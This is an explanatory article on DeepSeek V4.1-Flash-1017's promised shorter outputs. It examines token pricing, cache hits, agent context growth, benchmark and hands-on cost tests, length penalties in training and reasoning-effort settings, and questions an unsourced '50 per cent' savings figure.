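# Token-use reductions and shorter outputs in DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017

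## The October update and how its tokens are priced

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 17 October 2026. It replaced the 10 September version of V4.1-Flash in DeepSeek's chat products and on its API, which lets other people's programs use the model for a fee. In its English release note, DeepSeek (2026) promised stronger benchmark results, faster task completion and shorter outputs. DeepSeek did not change the prices.

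DeepSeek charges by the token, so a version that does the same work with fewer tokens costs customers less even if prices stay the same. The size of the saving is unclear. Some accounts put it at over 50 per cent, but that figure is not in the release note. The saving also depends on which tokens are cut, because DeepSeek charges 200 times as much for the most expensive kind as for the cheapest.

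### Tokens and reasoning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word. A fixed scheme called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens before the model processes it. *Models & Pricing*, DeepSeek's rate card, defines a token as the smallest unit that the model recognises, which may be a word, a number or a punctuation mark. DeepSeek charges per token, with one set of prices for input, which is everything the customer sends, and another for output, which is everything the model generates. Output costs more, partly because the model can process many input tokens at a time but has to generate its answer more or less in sequence.

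V4.1-Flash is a reasoning model, so its output is usually longer than its answer. Unless the customer switches reasoning off, the model works through a problem in writing before it gives its final answer. These reasoning tokens are charged at the full output price, even when a chat window hides them. QuickSilver Pro's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a reseller's page on the model's predecessor, reports that the message "Hi", a single token, can produce about 175 tokens of reasoning.

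On hard problems, the reasoning can run to many thousands of tokens. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running the model with its open-source serving program, reports that DeepSeek allowed at least 256,000 output tokens per response for its published benchmark scores. The guide also warns that if a customer sets a low output limit, the model may use the whole allowance on reasoning and return an empty answer, which can be mistaken for a fault. The customer still pays for the reasoning.

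"Shorter outputs" could mean shorter answers, less reasoning or both. DeepSeek's announcement mentions only "output length", which covers the two together. A chat user who never opens the reasoning might not see any difference, even if billed tokens fell a lot.

### How an agent rereads its own history

Much of the use of a model like this one comes from agents, which use the model to carry out a task over many steps. The program that runs the model this way is called a harness. DeepSeek makes its own, DeepSeek Harness, and Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also work with DeepSeek's API.

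Suppose someone asks an agent to repair a program that fails a test. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the request. The model reasons for a while and ends with a tool call, such as one to open a file. The harness opens the file, appends its contents to the text so far and sends it all back. The model reasons again and perhaps calls a tool to run the test. Each call to the model is one turn, and a task may take dozens. The harness has to resend the history each time because the model keeps no memory between calls.

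Some invented round numbers show how fast this adds up. Let the first message be 10,000 tokens long, and let every turn add 2,000 more, of which the model writes 500 and the tools return 1,500. Over 20 turns the model writes 10,000 tokens. Over the same 20 turns it receives 580,000 tokens of input, most of it text that it has already received before. In general, with a first message of B tokens, d new tokens per turn and n turns, the total input is

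nB + d × n(n − 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. If the same task took 40 turns, the output would double, but the input would more than triple, to 1.96 million tokens. Leaving out a token can therefore save money more than once, because it shortens the output of that turn and, if the harness would have kept the token, the input of every later turn. A model that needs fewer turns saves even more.

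### Cache hits and cache misses

Rereading the same text would be expensive if the service had to process it from scratch each time. For every token, the model computes a set of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses to process later tokens. DeepSeek stores these numbers in a KV cache. If the next request begins with the same text, the service loads the stored numbers instead of computing them again. Input tokens found in the cache are called cache hits, and those the service must process again are cache misses. DeepSeek has stored the cache on disk and charged less for hits since August 2024.

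A cache hit requires the beginning of the request to be unchanged, because the numbers stored for each token depend on all the tokens before it and none after it. Adding text at the end therefore leaves all the stored numbers valid. Changing a word near the start makes them wrong from that point on, even if the remaining 100,000 tokens are identical to those in the last request.

An agent that only adds to its history is close to the ideal case for caching. In the 20-turn example, 532,000 of the 580,000 input tokens would be hits if the service found everything except the newest addition. APIYI, a reseller of model access, reports a higher share from a favourable real test in *DeepSeek V4 Flash GA Launch* (2026). It sent a context of 322,000 tokens to the July version of V4-Flash, and 99.9 per cent of it came from the cache on the second round. The test covered one long context on an older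 model, and a busy agent will not always match it. In its documentation, APIYI tells customers to keep timestamps, random identifiers and user names at the end of the prompt, because a clock reading in the first line would turn nearly the whole context into misses at every turn.

Sacra's *DeepSeek pricing incentivizes prompt reuse* notes that the API gives customers separate counts of cache-hit and cache-miss tokens.

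### From V4-Flash to 1017

DeepSeek released V4-Flash on 24 April 2026 as the smaller companion of V4-Pro, according to its *Change Log* (2026). An update on 31 July, V4-Flash-0731, kept the same architecture and size. DeepSeek repeated only the post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text. With that change alone, the model outperformed the larger V4-Pro on independent tests, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. V4.1-Flash, released on 10 September, was a new model with a new architecture, and it could also handle images.

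The October release is more like the July one. vLLM's guide describes 1017 as a minor update that changes only the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The architecture, configuration, tokenizer and prompt encoding are the same as in the September version. Because the tokenizer is unchanged, the same text comes to the same number of tokens in both versions, so any drop in the token count reflects a change in what the model writes. A new tokenizer that cut text into larger pieces would have lowered the count even if the model wrote just as much.

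DeepSeek also kept the model's API name, `deepseek-flash`, so programs that call it have used 1017 since 17 October without any change to their code. DeepSeek's change log lists no separate name for the September version, so a customer who wants to compare the two on the official API needs records from before the switch. In September DeepSeek also temporarily pointed an older name, `deepseek-v4-flash`, to V4.1-Flash. Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud company, reported in a post updated on 19 October that the older name still worked. A program that has used it since April has probably run on four different models.

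Users can also compare the September and October versions by running their open weights. DeepSeek publishes 1017 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download, modify and run it. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reported the same terms for the September version. (DeepSeek later dropped the plan to retire V4-Pro.) vLLM's guide lists both sets of weights, with the September set labelled 0909, and the same command serves either. The weights take up about 511 gigabytes, which is too much for a desktop computer to run.

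### The price list

The prices for V4.1-Flash date from its launch on 10 September. The table uses figures from *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price* to compare them, in dollars per million tokens, with the rates that V4-Flash customers had paid since August.

| Period and tariff | Input, cache hit | Input, cache miss | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 10 September, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 |
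| Since 10 September, peak | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| 16 August to 10 September, off-peak | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 |
| 16 August to 10 September, peak | $0.014 | $0.44 | $1.32 |

Peak hours run from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek官宣调整flash系列模型定价* (2026), a news item from the Chinese outlet TMTPost on DeepSeek's price notice, gives them in Beijing time as 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00. The off-peak prices in the notice are 0.02, 1 and 4 yuan, in the same proportions as the dollar prices. Peak hours make up 35 of the week's 168 hours. Whether they matter depends a good deal on where the customer is; an ordinary working day in New York, for example, is entirely off-peak.

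Per token, a cache miss costs 50 times as much as a hit, and output costs four times as much as a miss. At off-peak rates, the invented 20-turn task costs about 1.5 cents: 0.6 for output, 0.72 for misses and 0.16 for hits. Without a cache, it would cost 9.3 cents. DeepSeek (2026) remarked in its September release note that charges for cache hits often make up a large share of what agents cost. In this example, that is true of long tasks but not short ones, since hits account for about a ninth of the bill at 20 turns and half of it at 200.

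DeepSeek kept its prices unchanged with 1017, according to its change log, and Yotta Labs listed the same dollar prices two days after the release. Until mid-August, a million output tokens from V4-Flash cost $0.28 at any hour. Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026) reported the rise to $1.32 at peak and half that off-peak, and a cut in September reversed only a little of the increase. Comparing an October bill with one from July therefore mixes the effect of these two price changes with any effect of shorter outputs. Token prices are the same for the September version and 1017, so only the amount and kind of text can differ between them.

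DeepSeek does not appear to have changed its token prices for the model since. Its change log, which runs to 13 November, lists no price change. On 26 November, Overfeed's *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) recorded prices of $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to companies hosting the model. These match DeepSeek's off-peak rates. But the OpenRouter listing had changed six times in ten days and had been as low as $0.02 for input and $0.108 for output, so it is weak evidence of DeepSeek's own prices. It does show that prices can change for customers who buy through an intermediary. Resellers may also not offer the off-peak rate. APIYI, for example, charged the peak rate for V4-Flash at all hours.

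With 1017, DeepSeek also opened its web search to API customers at $0.75 per 1,000 calls, a charge separate from its token prices. Searches made through DeepSeek's server-side tools in DeepSeek Harness, Claude Code and Codex remained free until 16:00 UTC on 31 October, when billing began. Each search costs as much as 1,250 output tokens at the off-peak rate, so an agent that searches often could produce fewer tokens in November than in September and still cost more to run.

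## What DeepSeek reported and what tests show

DeepSeek announced 1017 in English and Chinese on 17 October. It promised shorter outputs in both announcements but did not say how much shorter. The figure of over 50 per cent does not trace back to DeepSeek, and it is unclear who first published it. DeepSeek's own evidence on cost is a chart from one coding benchmark. The outside tests described below used earlier versions, so they can show how token use varies but not how much 1017 saves.

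### The wording of the promise

The English release note covers efficiency in one sentence, in which DeepSeek calls the new version "a Pareto improvement in performance and cost". That is a claim that the new version is better than the old one on at least one of those measures and no worse on the other.

This definition sets no minimum saving. A model would qualify if it solved more tasks at the same cost, or the same number for 2 per cent less. If the two measures are averages, a version could also qualify by costing less across a whole benchmark, even if it cost more on the kind of task that a particular customer runs.

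The Chinese announcement goes a little further. DeepSeek wrote that it had shortened both running time and output length so that users could finish tasks faster and for less money, and that the model had reached a new "Pareto optimum" of performance and cost in several harnesses. This second claim compares the model with every alternative, not just the September version, and means that no other model does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Even a very expensive model can be Pareto optimal if it has the highest score. The announcement has a cost chart for only one of the harnesses.

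DeepSeek also optimised 1017 for three harnesses, its own DeepSeek Harness and Tencent's CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy. It advises DeepSeek Harness users to upgrade to version 0.2.1-rc.1 or later, which makes before-and-after comparisons harder. The harness determines what text the model receives at each turn, so someone who upgraded the harness and the model in the same week cannot tell from the bill which upgrade reduced token use.

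The model card on Hugging Face seems to repeat the claim. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026), a news item that cites the card, reports reductions in execution time and output length but gives no amounts. vLLM's guide also repeats the claim of "shorter outputs" without a number.

In its announcements, DeepSeek names one training method, reinforcement learning with self-feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. DeepSeek does not explain "self-feedback", but the term suggests that the model's checks of its own work supply part of the reward. DeepSeek credits the method with better results on complete projects, such as games and 3D models, but does not say that it shortened the outputs. It may have done so, but that is a guess.

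DeepSeek illustrated the project building with a 3D model of the Forbidden City, a racing game, a recreation of the game Portal 2 and an animated history of the world. In the Chinese version, it added that these took few prompts and very few rounds of interaction in DeepSeek Harness. If a round is one call to the model, this would save tokens, because each extra call sends the history again. But a round could also mean one message from the user, in which case the agent may have made hundreds of calls between messages. DeepSeek doesn't give the number of calls or user messages.

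### How the press retold it

Chinese outlets reported the news within hours, and most stayed close to the announcement, but some small changes of wording matter when estimating a bill. DoNews's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 新版本发布* (2026) reports that the overall cost of a single call had fallen, whereas DeepSeek had written about the cost of completing a task. These two costs can move in opposite directions. If each call produced 30 per cent fewer output tokens but a task took 50 per cent more calls, the model would produce 5 per cent more output tokens per task, and the input would grow by much more.

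EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Launches V4.1 Flash AI Model With Faster Performance and Improved Efficiency* (2026) also changes DeepSeek's wording, from "shorter outputs" to "shorter responses". Most readers would take a response to be only the final answer, but DeepSeek also bills reasoning as output. The article explains the Pareto improvement as stronger capabilities without higher operating expenses, which is a fair account of the term and a more modest claim than a promise to halve token use.

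*DeepSeek官宣：“许愿式编程”成为现实* (2026), a report in National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), reprinted the cost chart and its caption but left out the sentence about running time and output length. Its readers would have learned that 1017 was cheap for its performance, but not that DeepSeek attributed any of this to shorter outputs.

### The 50 per cent figure and the three techniques

Some accounts say 1017 uses over 50 per cent fewer tokens in most scenarios and credit task-aware compression, dynamic context trimming and adaptive decoding. The English release note contains neither the figure nor the techniques, and the passage on efficiency in the Chinese announcement gives no percentage and names no technique. The reports by DoNews, EconoTimes and TechNode also omit the figure. Until someone finds these claims in a DeepSeek document, they are best treated as having no known source.

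The technique names do resemble things that DeepSeek has described. DeepSeek's technical report on the September version, *Pushing the Limits of KV Cache Compression*, has sections on "Compressed Sparse Attention 2" and on a component called DSpark. The title refers to compressing the stored keys and values. According to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), this reduces the cache to 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needed. DSpark performs speculative decoding, in which a fast component drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together.

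Both features make each token cheaper or quicker for DeepSeek to process, but they don't change the number of tokens. DeepSeek still bills a 1,000-token text as 1,000 tokens, however small its cache. The September version already had both features, so they cannot explain a difference between it and 1017. The similarity in names may be a coincidence. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Explained* (Aleinikov, 2026) similarly distinguishes between the architecture, which can explain why the model is efficient to serve, and a customer's total spending on their own tasks, which only measurement can establish.

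The October release changed only the weights, which cannot remove text from a request before the model receives it. If 1017 came with dynamic context trimming, the feature would have to be in the harness or in DeepSeek's service. Someone running the downloaded weights with other software would not get it.

Even if the figure were right, it would be hard to use, because it is unclear which tokens it counts. In the invented 20-turn task from the previous section, for example, the model writes 10,000 tokens and receives 580,000. If a new version wrote half as much at every turn and the harness kept everything it wrote, output would fall by 50 per cent, but the total of input and output would fall by only 9 per cent, and the bill at off-peak prices by about 26 per cent.

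Halving the total would take a different kind of change. If the model wrote as much as before at each turn but finished in 13 turns instead of 20, input and output together would fall by half, while output alone would fall by 35 per cent. Someone could describe either version as using 50 per cent fewer tokens.

"Most scenarios" is also unclear. Savings on short chat questions may not carry over to long agent tasks, and counting scenarios weights a trivial question the same as a task that costs a thousand times as much.

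Lowering the reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers, could reduce the token count without any improvement in the model. DeepSeek's benchmark scores come from runs at maximum effort, according to Yotta Labs. If the September version ran at maximum effort and 1017 ran at a lower setting, the token count could fall sharply even if both versions used the same number of tokens at equal effort. There is no evidence that the figure arose this way, but the possibility can't be ruled out without the effort settings for both versions.

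### DeepSeek's chart of success against cost

The best evidence DeepSeek published is a chart of results on DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark of programming tasks. It plots Pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt, against the average cost per task. According to the caption, the harness was mini-swe-v2, which is not among the three that DeepSeek singled out for optimisation. That makes the test somewhat more neutral, but it also means the chart doesn't show how much the optimisation saved in those three.

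In *DeepSeek新模型登场，用户要给AI付的钱又少了*, an article for the Chinese outlet Phoenix Tech, Dale (2026) read the main values off the chart. The best result for 1017 is 77.0 per cent, at an average cost of about 1.3 yuan per task, or roughly 20 US cents at the ratio between DeepSeek's yuan and dollar prices. The September version peaks at about 74 per cent, and the larger V4-Pro scores about 63 per cent. Several models from outside China cost tens of yuan or more per task at similar success rates.

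The chart shows some models at several reasoning-effort settings, so each of these models appears as a series of points. A series is more useful than a single score because higher effort generally costs more, and a version that looked cheap at one setting might just be reasoning less and solving less. Readers can compare the lowest cost at which each version reaches a given success rate. If 1017 is a Pareto improvement throughout, its series lies above or to the left of the September series.

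Dale gives no cost for the September version's best result, so readers can't calculate the saving between versions from the values in the article. The saving is also hard to read from the chart, because the cost axis is logarithmic and covers models that cost from about one yuan to tens of yuan. A saving of 10 or 20 per cent would matter to a customer with a large bill, but it appears on the chart as a small shift to the left.

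The cost doesn't show how many tokens were used, either. At off-peak prices, 1.3 yuan would buy 325,000 output tokens, 1.3 million input tokens that miss the cache or 65 million that hit it. A real task uses some mixture of the three, and neither the caption nor Dale's article gives the proportions. The cost could fall because of shorter reasoning, fewer turns or a higher share of cache hits. The caption also doesn't specify whether DeepSeek used off-peak prices or peak prices, which are twice as high.

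Cost per task also averages over failed and successful attempts. Dividing 1.3 yuan by the success rate of 0.77 gives about 1.7 yuan per solved task, the figure that matters to someone who pays for every attempt but can use only the correct ones. If an attempt cost the same with both versions, the rise in success rate from 74.2 to 77.0 per cent would lower the cost per solved task by just under 4 per cent. Any larger saving on this benchmark would have to come from cheaper attempts.

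Dale warns that the chart does not prove an advantage at every price, on every task or in every harness. The comparison with foreign models also provides little evidence about the token claim, because those models have different prices per token, and a model can be far cheaper than its rivals while using more tokens.

### The benchmark scores

DeepSeek reported gains on other benchmarks too. The table gives its scores for both versions, as Yotta Labs collected them.

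| Benchmark | What it tests | September version | 1017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Programming tasks | 74.2 | 77.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Agent work at a command line | 31.2 | 42.3 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Writing a whole code base from a description | 64.0 | 68.2 |
| AutomationBench | Automating workflows | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Difficult academic questions | 36.8 | 42.6 |

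The gain is smallest on DeepSWE, the benchmark in the cost chart, and largest on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On Humanity's Last Exam, 1017 matches V4-Pro's score of 42.7. The September version scored about six points lower.

These scores matter for cost even though they don't measure output length. On Terminal-Bench, the September version solved 31 per cent of tasks and 1017 solves 42 per cent. If the average cost per attempt stayed the same, the cost per solved task would fall by 26 per cent, even with no reduction in tokens. Customers with similar tasks might therefore save a good deal from the higher accuracy alone. If the September version already solved a customer's tasks nearly every time, higher accuracy can save them almost nothing, so their savings depend on the shorter outputs.

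The scores in the table come from runs at maximum effort, where the model reasons longest, so they don't show the gain at the lower settings many customers will use to save money. That gain could be larger or smaller. For instance, training may have removed repetition that appeared mostly in very long reasoning, in which case outputs would shrink a lot at maximum effort but hardly at all at a low setting.

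### Outside measurements of the September version

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of language models, measured the September version soon after its release. The model scored 40 on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, compared with 35 for V4-Flash, according to results dated 14 September and quoted by Yotta Labs. Artificial Analysis found large gains over V4-Flash on agent work and none on Humanity's Last Exam, which broadly matches the pattern in DeepSeek's own scores.

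The individual scores differ more. Artificial Analysis gave the September version 27 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where DeepSeek reported 31.2, and 69 per cent on AutomationBench, where DeepSeek reported 54.8. Presumably the two used different harnesses, settings or scoring. The 14-point gap on AutomationBench is larger than the gain DeepSeek reported there for 1017, which is under 6 points, so a 1017 score from one tester can't usefully be compared with a September score from another. Token counts also depend on the harness and the effort setting, so the same caution applies to them.

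Artificial Analysis also found that the September version, on DeepSeek's API, began to answer after 1.17 seconds and then generated 214 tokens per second, about as fast as V4-Flash. This speed is a baseline for the claim that 1017 completes tasks faster. 1017 could finish sooner by generating tokens at a higher rate or by generating fewer of them, but only generating fewer would lower the bill.

Other early evidence was less detailed. In a VentureBeat article on the model's launch prices and benchmark scores, Franzen (2026) reported that third-party results suggested good performance for the price, but no clear lead in intelligence. The article was published on the day of the September launch, five weeks before 1017 existed.

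Neither Yotta Labs nor Aleinikov reports an independent measurement of 1017's token use. Yotta Labs added DeepSeek's new scores to its post two days after the release. Aleinikov, who checked the documentation on 3 November, says that his article has no independent benchmark and that its cost examples are calculations.

### A hands-on test that came out more expensive

*DeepSeek V4.1 Flash实测，花3亿token，14组任务，居然比上代贵* (丸美小沐, 2026) gives the most detailed outside account of what the model uses tokens for. The reviewer gave a preview of V4.1-Flash and the older V4-Flash the same prompts for 14 groups of tasks in DeepSeek Harness. The tasks included describing images, building games, testing a share-trading strategy and writing a novel of 100,000 Chinese characters. DeepSeek charged the same prices for both models at the time.

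Early in the test, the preview generated about 284 tokens per second, compared with 97 for V4-Flash. This lead shrank as the test went on. The reviewer suspected that the servers had become busier but could not confirm it. Artificial Analysis later found little difference in speed between the released model and V4-Flash, so the threefold lead may have been partly due to conditions during the test. Despite being faster, the preview cost 36 per cent more, at 61.96 yuan compared with 45.47 yuan for V4-Flash.

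| Task and measure | V4.1-Flash preview | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 groups, cost | 61.96 yuan | 45.47 yuan |
| Large survival game, all tokens | 121 million | 36.5 million |
| 3D aircraft, all tokens | 8.97 million | 18.49 million |
| Puzzle game, all tokens | 8.05 million | 14.61 million |
| Puzzle game, output tokens | 113,000 | 150,000 |
| Puzzle game, time to finish | 34.5 minutes | 30.5 minutes |

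Judging by the task logs, sub-agents were the main source of extra token use. A sub-agent is a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job, with its own instructions and history. For the large survival game, the preview started 13 of them and used more than three times as many tokens as V4-Flash, which worked mostly in one session. For the novel, it started one for each of the first 24 chapters. Each had to read the same three background documents before starting, then check and revise its chapter. Together, the 37 sub-agents used over 100 million tokens, about a third of the preview's total.

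The novel also shows that a model can generate far more text than it delivers. The model generated 71,328 output tokens to produce Chapter 22, which is about 4,250 characters long. Over the whole novel, the preview generated four and a half times as many output tokens as V4-Flash, although its total token count was only 17 per cent higher. The two finished books were similar in length, and the reviewer preferred V4-Flash's.

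On other tasks, the preview used fewer tokens than V4-Flash, with a reduction of 51 per cent for the 3D aircraft and 45 per cent for the puzzle game. Output tokens for the puzzle game fell by only about 25 per cent, so the size of the saving depends on which tokens one counts. It also depends on which tasks are chosen. The total bill for the test rose by more than a third, but a selection of tasks like the aircraft would have supported a headline about halved token use.

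The puzzle game also took about four minutes longer despite the saving. The preview spent about 15.5 minutes generating text, against 23.4 for V4-Flash, but its tools ran for 18.7 minutes, against 6.6. More than ten minutes of that tool time went on searches for workable level layouts. The reviewer thought some of the extra checking improved the result, since the finished levels were closer to the reference pictures.

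These results compare V4-Flash, which has a different architecture, with an intermediate preview build from before the September launch, so they don't measure 1017. Some of the savings probably came from the preview's new ability to handle images, which the September version and 1017 also have. The puzzle game began from three reference pictures that V4-Flash could not view directly, so it tried to reconstruct them with other software. In one image-description task, V4-Flash took 751 seconds using this kind of workaround, while the preview answered in 7.6 seconds.

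The cost figures are also out of date. The test took place before the price cut of 10 September, which lowered the price of cache hits by about 60 per cent, more than it lowered the price of output. About 98.9 per cent of the preview's input came from the cache, so the 36 per cent gap would be wider or narrower at today's prices, depending on how each model's tokens were divided between cache hits, cache misses and output.

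How often the model starts sub-agents could also have changed, because that depends partly on post-training and partly on the harness, and DeepSeek has since released new weights and advised users to upgrade the harness. If 1017 delegates less often, a customer with long tasks could save far more than shorter answers alone would suggest, but if it delegates more often, the bill could rise even though each output is shorter.

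## How a model can be made to write less

DeepSeek has not explained how it shortened 1017's outputs. Known methods include training the model to reason more briefly, letting customers request less reasoning through a setting, and having the software that runs the model cut the reasoning off. Some of these methods reduce accuracy more than others. DeepSeek's technical report on the September version describes the training and the setting in detail, so it is the best guide to what may have changed in October.

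### Charging for length during training

When reinforcement learning rewards a model only for right answers, extra reasoning costs nothing. A model can then learn to check its answer four times when one check would do, because the extra checks sometimes catch an error and rarely lower the score. The usual remedy is to subtract a charge for length:

reward = score for the answer − k × (reasoning tokens ÷ reference length).

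The constant k sets how heavy the penalty is. DeepSeek used a penalty of this form for the September version and capped the total deduction.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, k is 0.2, the reference length is 10,000 tokens, and the deduction is capped at 0.5. The model solves a problem twice, once in 4,000 tokens and once in 20,000. The short solution gets a reward of 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 and the long one gets 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. Training compares each reward with the average for all attempts at that problem, here 0.76, so it makes reasoning like the short solution more likely and reasoning like the long one less likely. If the short attempt had been wrong, its reward would have been −0.08, and training would have favored the long one.

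The cap stops the deduction from growing past 25,000 tokens, so any correct answer earns more than any wrong one. Without it, a correct answer that took 60,000 tokens would earn −0.2, less than a wrong answer that took 4,000. But the cap also means that answers of 30,000 and 100,000 tokens have the same amount deducted, so the deduction does nothing to shorten the longest reasoning.

DeepSeek's formula counts only reasoning tokens, not those in the final answer or tool calls. A model trained this way could reason less but write longer answers by moving some of its working into them. Customers pay the same price for reasoning and answer tokens, so the longer answers would offset some of the savings from shorter reasoning.

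### Why developers scale the charge to difficulty

With a fixed penalty per token, more reasoning is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the penalty. In the example above, the penalty for 1,000 tokens is 0.02, so they have to raise that chance by more than 2 percentage points. On a simple sum, the model is almost certain to be right after a few hundred tokens, so more reasoning can't raise the chance by that much.

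Extra reasoning can be worth keeping on hard problems. On MathArena Apex, a set of very difficult competition mathematics problems, the September version solved 25.3 per cent at low effort, using an average of 29,100 tokens, and 65.6 per cent at maximum effort, using 86,100. The gain was only 0.7 percentage points per 1,000 extra tokens, so an uncapped penalty of 2 points per 1,000 would train the model to leave that reasoning out.

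A flat length penalty also works badly when every attempt fails. All the answers then score 0 apart from the penalty, so training favours the shortest failure. If a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts and training samples eight attempts at a time, all eight fail about 85 per cent of the time. Each of those groups trains the model to reason less on a problem that probably needs more reasoning. A rare success has a much stronger opposing effect, because its reward is far above the group's average. But some training methods also divide the rewards by their spread within the group, which can greatly amplify small differences in length among failures.

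Developers can avoid both problems by lowering the penalty on harder tasks, for example by multiplying it by the share of attempts that succeeded. If all eight attempts at an easy task succeed, the penalty is the full 2 points per 1,000 tokens. If only one in eight succeeds, the penalty falls to 0.25 points, and reasoning that gains 0.7 points per 1,000 tokens is worthwhile again. If none succeeds, the penalty is zero.

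The formula that DeepSeek published for the September version scales the charge to the requested reasoning effort instead:

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) ÷ τ).

Here b is the effort, a number from 1 to 100, and b_min is the lowest effort used in training. The constant k₀ is the penalty at b_min, and the penalty falls to about 37 per cent of its previous value each time effort rises by τ. During training, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each problem at each effort level and compared each answer only with others at the same level. Otherwise, low-effort answers could have lost just because their penalty was larger.

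DeepSeek chose this form because it expects the benefit of further reasoning to shrink exponentially too. The best length is where the benefit of another token equals the penalty for it. Because both are exponential, each extra point of effort adds the same number of tokens to that length. DeepSeek presents this as an approximation for a single problem, and the measured lengths do not follow it closely.

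Under this scheme the customer has to judge how hard the task is, but the model also adjusts its output length to the difficulty. At effort 25, it averaged 4,600 tokens on AIME 2026, an American school competition, and more than six times as many on MathArena Apex.

### Reasoning effort in V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek gives the model the effort number as ordinary text, in a line at the front of the system prompt, the standing instructions that open a request. The line begins "Reasoning Effort:", followed by the number and a note that higher values request more thorough reasoning. The number affects length because training penalized long reasoning less when the number was high, and no software enforces a length. Training used only a few levels, but DeepSeek found that numbers in between gave intermediate lengths.

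Changing the effort in the middle of a task changes the line at the front of the text, which should turn the whole history into cache misses. With a history of 100,000 tokens, the input for the next call would cost about 1.5 cents at off-peak prices, compared with 0.03 cents if the cache still worked. The difference would buy nearly 25,000 output tokens, so lowering the effort for a few easy turns can cost more than it saves.

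The same setting name can mean different levels of effort on DeepSeek's API and on a customer's own server, according to vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*.

| Effort number | Name on DeepSeek's API | Name in vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | none | low |
| 50 | low | high (also the default) |
| 75 | high | xhigh |
| 100 | max | max |

If a company used the September version through the API at "high" and then moved to 1017 on its own servers, still set to "high", the effort level would fall from 75 to 50. The outputs would probably get shorter even if the two versions were equally concise. vLLM also accepts a number, which avoids this mismatch.

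DeepSeek measured the September version at efforts from 25 to 100. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at each end of that range. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is an older and easier edition of the command-line benchmark from the previous section.

| Test | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1 | 76.3 |
| MathArena Apex, one of the eight | 25.3 | 65.6 |
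| DeepSWE v1.1 | 66.0 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.4 | 90.6 |

Effort 100 used roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens as effort 25, with ratios from 2.0 to 3.1 across the eight reasoning benchmarks. Lowering the effort from 100 to 25 therefore cuts output by about 60 per cent without changing the weights. This reduction is as large as the one some accounts attribute to 1017.

DeepSeek also states that efforts of 60 to 80 achieve most of the accuracy of effort 100 with less than half the tokens. vLLM's guide changes this to "well under half". DeepSeek's other figures make the stronger wording unlikely and cast some doubt on the original. If effort 100 takes 2.5 times the tokens of effort 25, then effort 25 uses 40 per cent as many tokens as effort 100. Output rises with effort, so efforts of 60 to 80 would have to use between 40 and 50 per cent for DeepSeek's claim to hold. On the benchmark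 where the ratio was only 2.0, effort 25 uses half the tokens of effort 100, so efforts of 60 to 80 can't use less than half.

The figures for agents suggest the same. DeepSeek reports that the final step up to effort 100 made agents' outputs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long, so outputs at the level just below were 56 to 63 per cent as long as those at effort 100. If that level was 80, the claim of less than half is wrong at that level. It could still be true if the final step started from a higher level, such as 90. Until a test on real tasks gives a better figure, it would be safer to budget for efforts of 60 to 80 using between half and two-thirds of the tokens used at effort 100.

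Even effort 25 keeps 88 per cent of the maximum score on the reasoning average, 89 per cent on DeepSWE and 91 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so keeping "most of the accuracy" is easy. DeepSeek calls the improvement from the final step "marginal", which suggests that the middle settings recover most of the remaining eight or nine points on average.

The pattern is less consistent within individual harnesses. DeepSeek ran DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Claude Code, mini-SWE and the minimal mode of DeepSeek Harness. Output grew with effort in all six combinations, but in most of them accuracy levelled off or dipped at some intermediate settings. On DeepSWE, Claude Code used few extra tokens at high effort and gained little accuracy, while DeepSeek Harness gained the most accuracy but used the most extra tokens. Lowering the effort might therefore save many tokens in one harness and few in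 another.

### What "adaptive decoding" could mean

Decoding is the process that turns a model's calculations into text. Some accounts credit "adaptive decoding" for 1017's lower token use, but researchers use that phrase and similar ones for several methods, only some of which reduce the number of tokens.

One such method stops the reasoning early. The serving software might interrupt the model every 1,000 tokens, prompt it for a provisional answer and end the reasoning after three identical answers in a row. If the full reasoning would have taken 12,000 tokens but the answer stopped changing by 3,000, the software would end it at 5,000 and save 7,000 output tokens, minus the few used for the provisional answers. A related method samples several complete answers to a question and stops sampling when enough of them agree. Both methods risk accepting a wrong answer that more reasoning or more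 samples would have corrected.

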